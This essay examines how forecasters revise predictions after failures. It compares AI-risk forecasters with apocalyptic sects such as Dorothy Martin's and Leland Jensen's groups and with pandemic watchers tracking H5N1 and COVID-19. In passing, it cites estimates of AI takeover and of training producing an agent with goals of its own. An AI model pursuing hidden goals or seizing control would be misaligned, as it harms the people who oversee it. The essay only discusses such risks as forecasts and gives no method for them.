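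Keeping a conclusion is unreasonable when the main argument for it made a prediction that failed, and the only support for the new argument is that it reaches the same conclusion. It is also suspicious when the person already knew the new argument, because their earlier estimate should have included it, and using it to replace the failed argument counts it twice.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a good example of how to revise a forecast. He had seen a 5 to 10 percent risk that training a network purely to predict text would produce an agent with goals of its own. Years of increasingly large models did not support this concern, and in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, he lowered the figure to between 1 and 5 percent. He still considered alignment hard, but he had never thought that this threat accounted for most of the difficulty. Readers can check the arithmetic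 because he gave the threat its own number. His 2026 forecast of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade does not contradict this revision.

Barnett moved further. In an April 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he listed ideas that had made him more optimistic than most effective altruists and less willing to support heavy regulation of AI. The community looks more flexible if people like him still count as members after they disagree, so anyone who studies such revisions should decide whom to include at the start.

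### The same test for sceptics

Sceptics also replace failed arguments. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models were doomed because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer would almost never be right.

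The formula assumes that a model never notices and repairs its own mistakes. By May 2026, METR had measured a model that succeeded four times out of five on software tasks that take an expert about three hours. LeCun had acknowledged that a major redesign might solve the problem, and he could argue that newer training methods count as one. But he would need to show that he had something like them in mind in 2023.

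Gary Marcus has a better excuse of this kind, since he argued for many years that neural networks need help from older, rule-based methods, such as those that check proofs. A defender could credit some of AI's success in mathematics to that combination. But Marcus dismissed the result Eric Schmidt forecast in mathematics, regardless of method, and AI achieved it 14 months later.

How a sceptic should update her estimate of catastrophic risk depends on how she reached it. Suppose she gave AI a 10 percent chance of ever surpassing human researchers and a 1 percent chance of causing extinction if it did, for a total of 0.1 percent. If recent progress raises the first figure to 90 percent and the second stays the same, the total becomes 0.9 percent. If she still says 0.1 percent, she has kept her conclusion even though the reasons for it changed, which is what critics accuse Yudkowsky of doing.

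The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, by contrast, already gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outthink humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, so even certainty about that would raise their median forecast only from 0.12 percent to about 0.13 percent. Bensinger's point applies to them in reverse, because impressive systems mainly give them reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Evidence about how the systems behave should move them more, as they had said.

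Superforecasters have revised their capability forecasts since 2022. Asking the same people again for their estimates of extinction risk would show whether their reasons for giving low estimates had changed while the estimates stayed the same.

Ramez Naam's newer objection is that high benchmark scores do not carry over to messy office work. He supports it with the companies' own data, so it is more than a convenient substitute for the old limits. It could still become one unless he says now how well AI must do at ordinary work, and by when, for him to give it up.

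## Comparing with apocalyptic movements after failed prophecies

People who suspect AI forecasters of keeping a conclusion after its reasons have failed often compare them to doomsday cults. Their beliefs about such cults come largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Yudkowsky's idea of evaporative cooling also draws on it. If the book is right, a failed forecast could leave the AI-risk community more convinced and more active in recruiting, but archival research from 2025 suggests that the book is wrong about the group it describes, and studies of other groups have mostly found something different.

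### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from space sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. She said they had told her that a flood would devastate much of North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

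Festinger and his colleagues expected the failure to strengthen the group's faith. Their reasoning became the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Someone who has lost a job over a prophecy can't easily admit that it was false, so he looks for support, and every new convert makes the prophecy seem more believable. The researchers thought this would happen only if members believed deeply, had acted on the belief in ways that were hard to undo, and had one another's support. The prediction also had to be specific, and its failure had to be undeniable.

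By their account, events confirmed this. No saucer came, and before dawn on December 21 Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away now telephoned them with the news. The psychologists concluded that the most committed believers had kept their faith and begun to recruit, and they implied that something similar might explain the spread of early Christianity.

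### What the researchers' notes show

Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan became available in early 2025, according to Bunk's *It’s One of the Most Influential Social Psychology Studies Ever*. Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar who trained as a political scientist, compared them with the book *When Prophecy Fails* and with UFO magazines of the period. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), he concluded that every major claim in the book is false.

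The group was recruiting long before the flood was due. Since April 1954, Martin had received messages telling her to spread the news. Laughead sent his first public letter to more than 50 recipients. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that apparently none of them had printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, with a sequel in October. Riecken wrote in his own notes from December 18 that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

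The book also treats similar events differently depending on their date. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On December 18, after the saucers had first failed to arrive, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half. The psychologists counted the first visit as part of a quiet period and the second as an example of vigorous recruiting.

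The group dissolved soon after the failure. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She went on to lead other followers under the name Sister Thedra, but none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prediction or the message that cancelled it.

The psychologists also helped to cause what they were observing, so their study cannot show what the group would have done alone. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and Martin told him he was God's favourite son. When the saucers failed to appear, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was losing faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had cut all his ties and could not allow himself to doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone.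 Martin cheered up at once and wrote the message about the light. Another observer had gained entry by inventing a dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood, and Martin took the arrival of such people as independent confirmation. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the psychologists and their observers made up a third of the membership.

Some of Kelly's conclusions go further than his evidence. The historian Aaron Gulyas, who studies UFO belief, told The Debrief that the focus on recruiting seemed narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. He also thought the study's flaws weakened the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly seemed to believe. Martin's remark about not expecting a physical pickup is as much a reinterpretation as a confession, and Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally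 recanted. Kelly accuses the psychologists of knowing that their claims were false, but the notes are better evidence of meddling and selective reporting than of what the psychologists privately believed.

Kelly and Gulyas partly disagree about which belief had to survive for a case to count as persistence. Kelly counts only the prophecy and its reinterpretation, and points out that Festinger and his colleagues did the same with older sects, treating a failed prediction of the Second Coming as refuting the sect, not Christianity. The same question will come up if an AI forecaster gives up a date for superintelligence but still thinks superintelligence would be dangerous. Under Kelly's standard, that forecaster has abandoned the failed belief, while under Gulyas's this might count as persistence. Kelly's standard is fairer here, because superintelligence arriving later than predicted is little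 evidence about how dangerous it will be.

### Other groups whose dates passed

Other researchers had looked for a burst of recruiting and not found one. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear attack. *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) reports that 135 members went into fallout shelters and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days. They came out saying that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn others. They seemed as convinced as ever but did not try to win converts, although they had plenty of chances.

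Balch and his colleagues studied a Baha'i sect in Missoula, Montana, whose leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, predicted nuclear war for 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. Some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near him, and others ran up debts building shelters. The researchers joined the sect openly, with Jensen's permission, and spent the evening underground with the believers. In one shelter, hardly anyone mentioned the bombs after 5:55, and a large group went out to a restaurant.

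Some 80 people came to the last communal meal before the date. Not counting Jensen and his wife, 36 came to the next one, 17 days after the failure, and by late September only 11 did. Jensen urged them to teach as never before and brought a box of his books for them to hand out, but nobody took one. Yet after six months, Balch and colleagues found only four people in Missoula who had stopped believing in him, although nearly everyone outside Montana left the faith. Attendance had fallen by 86 percent while professed belief in Missoula had hardly changed, a difference partly explained by the fact that some of the 80 were merely friends and relatives.

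Balch and colleagues attributed the pattern to what happened in the first hours. The Pentecostals had an intercom between their shelters and a leader who could quickly explain the failure to everyone. Jensen's followers were scattered and heard his explanations piecemeal. Kelly's findings make the comparison's third case, Martin's group, unusable. The explanation is still supported by the contrast between Missoula, where believers had one another, and the isolated groups in other states.

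The sect then made a long series of failed predictions while researchers were observing it, which is rare. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, counted 20 specific predictions up to 1995, two by Jensen and 18 by his deputy, Neal Chase.

| | 1980 | 1986–87 | 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prediction | Nuclear war kills a third of humanity | Halley's comet hits the Earth | A nuclear bomb destroys New York |
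| Members' preparations | Shelters, supplies, civil defence classes | Hardly any | Very few |
| When members made excuses | After the date | Before and after | Before and after, if at all |
| Mood afterwards | Confusion; recruiting stopped | Business as usual | Business as usual; recruiting continued |

Jensen and Chase behaved much as Festinger would have expected. They issued new press releases after each failure, and in 1994 Chase advertised a "100 percent track record". At various times they said that a prediction had come true spiritually, that God had granted a reprieve, or that they had miscalculated. A bomb went off at the World Trade Center in February 1993, three months after one of Chase's dates for the destruction of New York, and he used a Bible verse to explain the gap.

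Ordinary members lost interest in the predictions. Before a predicted date, they began to say that Jensen was only human or that the date might be another test, and they put their energy into committees, a choir and a television show. By 1996 the researchers found only one member who still cared much about the dates. Most of those who left in the 1990s did so over doctrine or interference in their private lives, not over the prophecies.

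In 1983 Balch and colleagues described Jensen's own efforts to spread his message in 1980 as subdued, but in 1997 Balch and colleagues wrote that both leaders had responded to failure by increasing their efforts to spread the message. This discrepancy makes the contrast between leaders and followers less certain for the first failure than for the later ones.

Jehovah's Witnesses are a much larger group, and many of them expected the end of the present world around 1975. A critical website, JWfacts, lists the average number of "publishers", members who report time spent preaching. That number rose by 49 percent between 1970 and 1975, reached 2.14 million in 1976, fell by 2.4 percent over the next two years, and had passed its 1976 peak by 1980. The decline was much steeper in some countries, such as Korea, where the number fell by 26 percent in a little over three years. The worldwide figures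 are net, so new arrivals could have offset many departures. According to Kelly, Joseph Zygmunt in 1970 and Richard Singelenberg in 1989 both found that the Witnesses' failed predictions had hurt their recruiting.

The Millerites are the usual example of a movement that continued after its prophecy failed. William Miller, an American Bible student with about 50,000 followers, expected Christ's return in 1843 and then twice in 1844. Miller admitted his error, but Hiram Edson, who had waited with other believers on the last of these dates, decided that Christ had been due to enter a sanctuary in heaven that day rather than leave one. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of his interpretation.

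### Whether groups usually survive

For decades, most specialists thought that such groups generally carry on. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, rejected the claim about recruiting but argued that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups. A prediction is only one part of a group's life, along with rituals, friendships and a broader set of beliefs. Members therefore gather to comfort one another, and in time they decide that the predicted event did happen, but invisibly. After the English prophet Joanna Southcott failed to give birth to a holy child in 1814, one of her followers taught that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven. In 1999 the sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the research and agreed with Festinger that many groups outlast a failed prophecy.

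Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that groups most often end after their prophecies fail, and that scholars missed this because of survivorship bias. The bias could be large. If, for example, 80 of 100 groups dissolved within a year of a failed prophecy, a scholar who started looking ten years later might find 18 of the 20 survivors, which have offices and newsletters, but only eight of the 80 that dissolved. She would report that 18 of 26 groups, or 69 percent, survived, when the true figure is 20 percent.

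Even the published cases were weaker evidence of survival than they looked. Kelly reports that two of the five groups Melton cited as survivors had fallen apart immediately, a third had lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of a fourth. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source said it no longer existed. The Millerites are also a weaker case than today's millions of Adventists suggest. The Adventist church had about 3,500 members when it formally organized in 1863, about 7 percent of Miller's reputed following, so most of its growth came from later converts.

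Kelly's correction is convincing for small, new groups but weaker for groups with older foundations, as he partly recognizes. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* argues that groups do better after a failure if they base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on one person's revelations. The AI-risk community relies on such an authority too, since its members appeal to published measurements and ordinary scientific reasoning. It also has paid jobs, research institutes and donors. It would probably survive a badly wrong forecast, but its survival would not indicate whether its other forecasts were right.

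### The argument from failed doomsday predictions

People use this history to dismiss AI risk. They argue that predictions of doom have always failed, so forecasts of AI catastrophe, which are also predictions of doom, will probably fail too.

For human extinction, the first premise is true, but it would be true for anyone alive to check it. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each receive one extinction warning per century, and one warning in ten is correct. After ten centuries, 0.9¹⁰ of the planets, about 350, still have people on them. Historians on each of these planets will find ten warnings and ten failures, exactly as they would if no warning were ever correct. Their survival is some evidence that the warnings are worthless, since it is about three times as likely in that case (1/0.35), but the unbroken list of failures adds no further evidence.

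This defence does not cover most of the cases above, though. Jensen expected two-thirds of humanity to survive the first hour, and Martin expected her own followers to watch from a saucer. Either event would have had witnesses, so the failures are evidence against predicting disasters from pyramids or messages from space. The premise that warnings always fail is also false for disasters short of extinction. In 2002 the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* warned that a hurricane could flood the city, and in 2005 Hurricane Katrina put about four-fifths of it under water.

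The second premise depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a base rate. A rule from the mathematician Laplace gives a rough starting point. If n similar predictions have all failed, the chance that the next one comes true is 1/(n + 2), assuming that every success rate seemed equally likely at first. That chance is 4.5 percent after 20 failed prophecies, 1 percent after 100, and 0.1 percent after 1,000. The answer therefore depends heavily on how many prophecies the critic lists and on whether each one resembles AI at all.

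Other reference classes lead to different conclusions. Worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study compared AI with the arrival of humans among large animals, which suggests a very high risk. Another possible class is alarms about new technology, some false and some accurate. A third is earlier forecasts by the same people who now warn about AI. That class is small, but it fits better than the Millerites do, and it includes Yudkowsky's failed forecast about nanotechnology. Each class leaves out something important, and nobody has a neutral way to choose among them.

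AI forecasts differ from the prophecies in ways that bear on accuracy. Most forecasters state probabilities, which others can score over many questions. They cite measurements that outsiders can examine, such as METR's time horizons, and they have moved their dates earlier and later as the measurements changed. Many AI researchers outside the community share some of its concern. Religious prophecy often has a different purpose. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, argues that the Watch Tower Society, which directs the Jehovah's Witnesses, does not regard prophecy as a prediction that could fail.

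But numbers make a forecast reliable only if what they measure has a tested connection to the predicted event. Miller had calculations too, and Chase said that his predictions came from research and logic and could therefore be mistaken. METR's time horizons have a tested connection to what AI can do on software tasks, but much less of one to whether AI would kill anyone. Forecasts of capability therefore belong with other technology forecasts, where the community's recent record is decent, while forecasts of extinction rest largely on untested judgment and are harder to distinguish from older warnings of doom.

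A base rate is also only a starting point. The 1 percent from a list of 100 failed prophecies is equivalent to odds of 1:99. If measurements and outside support were ten times as common among warnings that came true as among false alarms, a warning with both would have odds of 10:99, or about 9 percent. The factor of ten is invented, but historians could estimate the real one by collecting old warnings of floods, wars and financial crashes, both true and false, and recording which features each had before anyone knew the outcome.

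Even if both premises were sound, the conclusion that the catastrophe will probably not happen would contradict few of the forecasts. Most already imply it, such as Paul Christiano's 10 percent for an AI takeover within a year. The conclusion does contradict Yudkowsky, who is close to certain of disaster. To rebut the others, a critic has to show that the probability is far lower than they think, and can't do that with a list of failed prophecies without also arguing for which cases belong on it.

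### Likenesses that remain

The AI-risk community shares several features with these movements that are relevant to commitment bias. We can see them by going through the conditions under which Festinger and his colleagues expected belief to survive a failed prophecy.

| Condition | Jensen's group in April 1980 | The AI-risk community |
|---|---|---|
| Deep conviction | Most members | Varies widely; many members think catastrophe unlikely |
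| Actions that are hard to undo | Shelters, debts, moving house | Careers, resignations, public warnings |
| A specific prediction | To the minute | Often for capability, rarely for harm |
| Undeniable failure | Yes | Possible for a capability date; a single probability of harm can't fail outright |
| Support from fellow believers | Strong in Missoula | Strong, especially around San Francisco |

The most obvious similarity is urgency. Jensen's followers worked in his print shop until two or three in the morning to finish his book before the bombs fell, and forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 also have reason to feel that time is short. People who feel this way have little energy for checking whether they are right. Another similarity is sacrifice. Laughead lost his university job for promoting Martin's teachings, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger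 he saw. Giving something up shows sincerity, but it also makes it harder to change one's mind later.

Apocalyptic movements and AI-risk communities both offer their members status. Laughead told visiting teenagers that only 144,000 people would be saved, which he called "pretty select", and Jensen promised successful recruiters a high place in God's kingdom. Members of the AI-risk community can feel that they understand something important that most people have missed. The best known have addressed senators and appeared in newspapers around the world, and they would lose some of that attention if they announced that the danger had been small. Close friendships also make dissent harder in both kinds of group. But Jensen's followers had few close ties with outsiders, while many AI safety researchers work every day beside people who disagree with them.

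Some of these similarities may come from selection rather than commitment. *Prophecy and Dissonance*, a reassessment of research on Festinger's theory, suggests that dissonance might explain why people join prophetic movements. If people who already feel that something is badly wrong with the world are drawn to groups that explain the feeling, their conviction after a failed prophecy may partly be a trait they had before joining.

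The comparison with apocalyptic movements does not directly show whether AI is dangerous. Jensen's reasons for expecting nuclear war were worthless, and his followers behaved much like other disappointed believers, but the danger of nuclear war was real, and studying the sect alone would not have revealed it. On June 3, 1980, five weeks after the date Jensen predicted, a faulty computer chip made American warning screens show Soviet missiles in flight, and bomber crews started their engines.

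The record of failed prophecies is more useful for predicting how people will behave if a forecast fails. It suggests that the AI-risk community would probably not respond to a missed date by recruiting heavily. Prominent forecasters might go on defending their work while others quietly stopped organizing their lives around the forecasts. Forecasts could shift from one great event to a series of smaller ones, and people could come to maintain institutions for their own sake.

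Martin said in 1954 that the believers' spiritual light had prevented the flood. If governments slow AI down and no catastrophe follows, campaigners will similarly say that their warnings worked. Unlike Martin's claim, theirs could be true, because a law can delay a technology. To make the claim testable, campaigners would have to say beforehand which precautions would lower the risk, by how much, and what they expect to happen without them.

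Balch's findings also suggest what to record before January 2028, the date by which the AI Futures Project expects that a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist. Leaders' statements would be a poor guide to the community's reaction. Observers would learn more from applications to AI safety courses, donations, attendance at meetings and anonymous forecasts from ordinary members, provided someone starts collecting these before the date. They could also track caveats. Jensen's followers began to make excuses in advance after one failed prophecy, so an observer could compare the caveats that forecasters publish late in 2027 with those they attached to the same forecasts in November 2026.

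## Comparing with pandemic watchers

Pandemic watchers are in some ways a better comparison for the AI-risk community than doomsday sects, because the danger they warn about is real and keeps returning. Some are professionals at universities or bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO). Others are volunteers who search foreign news reports for clusters of unexplained illness. Sharon Sanders runs one volunteer site, FluTrackers, from her home in Florida. In *Dear media* (Sanders, 2020), she described its budget as "shoestring". ProMED is a larger public network that reports outbreaks in people and animals. Several bird-flu blogs date from the 2000s, and one, Avian Flu Diary, published its 19,439th post on December 2, 2026.

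Pandemic watchers probably have biases like those of AI forecasters. Few people would start a website about bird flu unless they already thought it was dangerous, and someone who has written thousands of posts has a large personal stake in the subject.

### Alarms from 1976 to 2009

Early in 1976 some soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught flu. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The public health specialist Harvey Fineberg told WNYC Studios that government scientists identified a swine flu virus of the type they associated with the 1918 pandemic. The government decided to vaccinate almost the entire population, but the virus never spread. Officials then linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses and sometimes kills, and withheld the remaining stocks. The story comes from Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978),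 a review that the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, commissioned.

The next alarm concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed dozens of people in Asia by 2005. On September 29 that year, the United Nations put David Nabarro, a British doctor, in charge of its response. He told reporters he was nearly certain that a pandemic would come soon, and that it could kill between 5 and 150 million people, according to CIDRAP (2005), an infectious-disease news service. RFE/RL (2005) reported that he thought a mutant of H5N1 was the likely cause. Dawn's *WHO backs away from forecast of 150m flu deaths* reports that the WHO distanced itself from his upper figure within a day.

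Published estimates of the death toll already varied enormously. The estimates below come from Dawn, The Independent and CIDRAP, including CIDRAP's *Scale of flu pandemic not predictable, WHO says*.

| Estimate | Deaths worldwide |
|---|---|
| WHO's working forecast, 2005 | 2 to 7.4 million |
| US planning figure from 1999, extended to the world | About 4.4 million |
| US health secretary, 2004, citing the WHO | 30 to 70 million |
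| WHO's Asia-Pacific chief, 2004 | 100 million |
| Nabarro, 2005 | 5 to 150 million |
| Highest scientific prediction | 360 million |

All of these figures are conditional on a pandemic happening, so none of them is an estimate of how likely one was. News reports mostly repeated Nabarro's 150 million, much as they repeat the highest estimates of AI risk.

The H5N1 pandemic has still not come. Herriman (2026), in *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam*, reports 1,005 human cases in 25 countries between January 2003 and October 2026.

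In 2009 a different virus, the H1N1 swine flu, did cause a pandemic. Experts first noticed it in North America, while many of them were watching birds in Asia. It was much milder than they had feared. Later studies raised the death toll considerably, but it stayed well below two million, the low end of the WHO's range. Someone who said in 2005 that a flu pandemic was coming soon could claim success four years later, despite naming the wrong virus and expecting far more deaths. At the historical rate of about three flu pandemics a century, there was already about a 13 percent chance of one within four years (1 − (29/30)⁴).

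Critics also questioned whether the 2009 outbreak should count as a pandemic. Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, who complained that the WHO had dropped severity and complete novelty from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared. A looser definition lets some false alarms count as correct forecasts. The same could happen in AI if forecasters loosen their definitions of "AGI" or "catastrophe" after making their predictions.

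### A number for H5N1

Guenter Stertenbrink, an amateur who took part in the website Flu Wiki, spent more than a year asking experts for the probability of an H5N1 pandemic, but hardly any would give one. His exchange with Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, appears in *Likelihood of a severe pandemic* (Stertenbrink, 2005).

Sandman first estimated the odds from history. There are about three flu pandemics a century, so the chance of one is about one in 30 a year. Only one in about 500 years of records was as bad as 1918, so the chance of another that severe is about one in 500 a year. He then explained that these rates did not settle the question, because scientists had never before watched a flu virus spread widely among birds and infect people scores of times. H5N1 would be the first such case on record, whether or not it caused a pandemic. He guessed that experts would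 split into a larger group who relied on precedent and a smaller group who felt this virus was different. The Forecasting Research Institute found much the same split over AI in 2023.

Sandman thought nobody needed a numerical estimate of the risk, because moderate preparation was worthwhile regardless. Stertenbrink disagreed, arguing that a government can't choose between spending $70 million and $71 billion without one. He assumed a 30 percent chance of a mild pandemic costing $100 billion and a 10 percent chance of a severe one costing $800 billion. The expected loss is $30 billion plus $80 billion, or $110 billion, so preparation that halves it is worth up to $55 billion. President Bush had asked for about $7 billion. Stertenbrink's probabilities were guesses, but anyone who disagreed with the result could see which one to change.

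He also put expected H5N1 deaths over the next five years at ten million. The actual number was a few hundred. This is only weak evidence against his estimate, because an expected value is an average over many possible futures, most of them harmless.

Other warnings from 2005 were plainly wrong to say that a pandemic was due. In *Expert Predicts 'Perfect Setup' for Avian Flu Pandemic*, an expert told ABC News that there had been ten pandemics in 300 years and "we're due for another one sometime soon". If the yearly chance is steady, the time since the last pandemic doesn't make another more likely. At that rate, a gap of at least 37 years, the time since the Hong Kong flu of 1968, would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

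### The first notices from Wuhan

The volunteers' best-known success came on December 30, 2019. Sanders recalls that at 11:40 that night she was checking FluTrackers one last time when she saw a new post by an occasional contributor called "penguinsix". It relayed a Hong Kong newspaper's report that 27 people with links to a market in Wuhan had an acute respiratory illness. Farhi (2020), who profiled her for the Washington Post, writes that she stayed up almost until dawn collecting more information. ProMED's notice, *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), is time-stamped 23:59 the same day. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 31, 2019* named FluTrackers, Avian Flu Diary and ProMED as sites following the outbreak.

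These sites detected an outbreak very early, but they did not forecast a pandemic. Chinese officials and journalists had produced the information, and the first posts described the cause as still unclear. ProMED also issues notices about many outbreaks that stay small. In November 2023, for example, it issued an alert about "undiagnosed pneumonia" in Chinese children (Greek City Times, 2023), and no pandemic followed. That does not make the alert a failure, because such notices are meant to prompt doctors to look into a possible outbreak.

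### Did rationalists and effective altruists call COVID-19 early?

Members of the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, often say they saw COVID-19 coming. People use this claim as a reason to trust the same community about AI.

The strongest case for the comparison begins with Matthew Barnett, who later argued that GPT-4 had made part of alignment easier. In late January 2020 he posted *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He put the chance that the virus would kill over 50 million people within a year at more than 2 percent, and urged readers to prepare. 80,000 Hours released a podcast episode about the virus in early February, and Yudkowsky was posting about the markets' response by February 17. According to Econlib, the investor Wei Dai made a lot of money betting that shares would fall.

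Barnett deserves credit for speaking up early, though his estimate was less remarkable. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 2 or 3 percent chance to an even worse outcome, more than 100 million deaths. The event he described did not happen, and the confirmed toll after a year was about two million. Almost two years later, he recalled that it had seemed "very clear" the virus would go global, but his original post was more cautious.

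Readers who replied to Barnett disagreed widely. One offered an even bet that confirmed deaths in 2020 would stay below 10,000, but within days of finding a taker he thought he would probably lose. Confirmed deaths that year reached about 1.8 million. Another reader multiplied a one-third chance of a pandemic by a one-half chance of infection and a 9 percent chance of death, and got one death for every 67 people, or more than 110 million. A third bet the second £500 to £50 that the toll after a year would be less than a tenth of that, and was right.

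LessWrong itself was slower. *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?* counted six posts about the virus up to February 20, 2020, the date it gives for the start of the stock market crash. Posting surged only after February 27, about a week later. One reader replied that the market's real fall began on February 24, which would shorten the delay. Another pointed out that counting posts doesn't measure their quality, so the graph would look the same even if someone had published a perfect survival guide on February 11.

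A later audit was harsher. Yarrow, in *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, compared the forum's posts with public events.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 24–26 | In a poll, 37 percent of Americans are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US |
| February 2 | The New York Times reports that many leading experts expect a pandemic |
| February 25 | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tells Americans to prepare; San Francisco declares an emergency |
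| February 26 | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine |
| February 28 | LessWrong carries its most prominent post telling readers to prepare |

Yarrow's conclusion that the community's story about itself was a myth is right about the forum but too strong about the people. The audit compares one website with the earliest warnings from newspapers, governments, polls and shops, and almost any single group would look slow next to the earliest of so many sources. It also misses private preparation. One LessWrong user started preparing early enough to alarm a friend into doing the same, but posted no warning, reasoning that others could reach the same conclusion. A hospital worker in Australia found that LessWrong was two or three days ahead of his managers.

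One participant in a mid-January forecasting contest among rationalists, however, recalled that only one entrant gave better than even odds to 10,000 deaths. The people who were early had mostly learned from the experts. Slate Star Codex lists the economist Robin Hanson among those who got the virus right. Windows on Theory's *Experts shmexperts* (2020) went through his tweets and found nothing up to February 13 that readers could not have got from epidemiologists.

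Yarrow quotes at length an April 2020 assessment by Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks and an effective altruist. Lewis thought many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most people, but he found much of their later discussion ignorant and overconfident. He judged that the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of that discussion. He compared effective altruists who reached a right answer for poor reasons to stopped clocks.

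On balance, a few members were weeks ahead of the public, and the community as a whole was perhaps days ahead. Neither was clearly ahead of infectious-disease specialists. This is a respectable record for amateurs, but it gives little reason to prefer the community's judgment to that of experts on AI or any other subject.

### How to judge a warning system

Professional forecasters did badly on COVID-19 too. On February 20, superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance that there would be at least 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. Their Brier score on that question is (0.03 − 1)² ≈ 0.94. Scott Alexander, who cites the forecast in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), argues that people failed worse at deciding how to act than at predicting. He says journalists waited for proof of a disaster when a 10 percent chance would have justified action. He praises Kelsey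 Piper, a journalist he knew through the rationalist community, who wrote on February 6 that the virus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic but still might. She then wrote a second article urging people to prepare.

Alexander also admires the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people to prepare for COVID-19 in February 2020. In 2014 she had quoted a CDC projection of a million Ebola cases within months, but only about 30,000 occurred. He does not count this as a failed prediction, because she meant only that the danger was serious enough to prepare for. That may be fair to Tufekci, but if a warning counts as wise whether or not the disaster comes, nobody can tell good warners from bad ones. To compare them, we need the hit rate (the share of disasters that a warning preceded), the false-alarm rate (the share of quiet periods in which someone warned anyway), and the base rate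 (how often the disaster happens).

Suppose 5 percent of years bring a pandemic, and watchers warn before 80 percent of these and in 20 percent of other years. In 1,000 years:

| | Pandemic | No pandemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No warning | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The watchers are very useful, because a pandemic is about 13 times as likely in a year when they warn of one (17.4 percent) as in a year when they don't (1.3 percent). They would still look like alarmists, because only 40 of their 230 warnings come true.

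Acting on every warning means paying for precautions 230 times and avoiding a loss 40 times, so it is worthwhile if the loss avoided is more than about six times the cost (230/40). This loss is only the damage that acting would prevent, which is smaller than the total damage of a pandemic. If it is more than 77 times the cost (770/10), acting is worthwhile even in years without a warning, and the watchers no longer affect the decision. Their warnings matter most for precautions between these limits, such as ordering extra vaccine. Permanent measures, such as a laboratory network, may be worth having regardless of the warnings.

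An assessment of precautions must include the harm they do. In 1976 that harm included cases of paralysis. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) describes a president's choice between risking neglect of public health and giving people a treatment they may not need.

The base rate has a large effect on the result. The table keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates.

| Base rate per year | Warnings that come true | Loss avoided must exceed the cost by |
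|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 6 times |
| 1 in 30 (any flu pandemic) | 12% | 8 times |
| 1 in 500 (as bad as 1918) | 0.8% | 126 times |

A high hit rate alone does not demonstrate forecasting skill. A blog that warns of a pandemic every year will have warned before every pandemic, but its warnings will come true at the base rate, so they carry no information about timing.

Nobody can fill in these numbers for the real watchers. The well-known cases are a biased sample, because historians remember great successes and expensive mistakes. A proper study would decide in advance which posts count as warnings, collect every warning on FluTrackers, ProMED and the blogs, and record what happened next. Even that study could not measure a hit rate precisely, because there have been too few pandemics since 1976.

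### What watchers did after false alarms

Some pandemic watchers became less alarmed. Sandman's December 2004 column, *Pandemic Influenza Risk Communication*, discussed how to alert the public to H5N1. In mid-2008 he added a note to the column on his website, saying that experts had believed a devastating pandemic might be just around the corner, "and so we thought so too". He still considered the risk serious but felt "much less sense of imminence".

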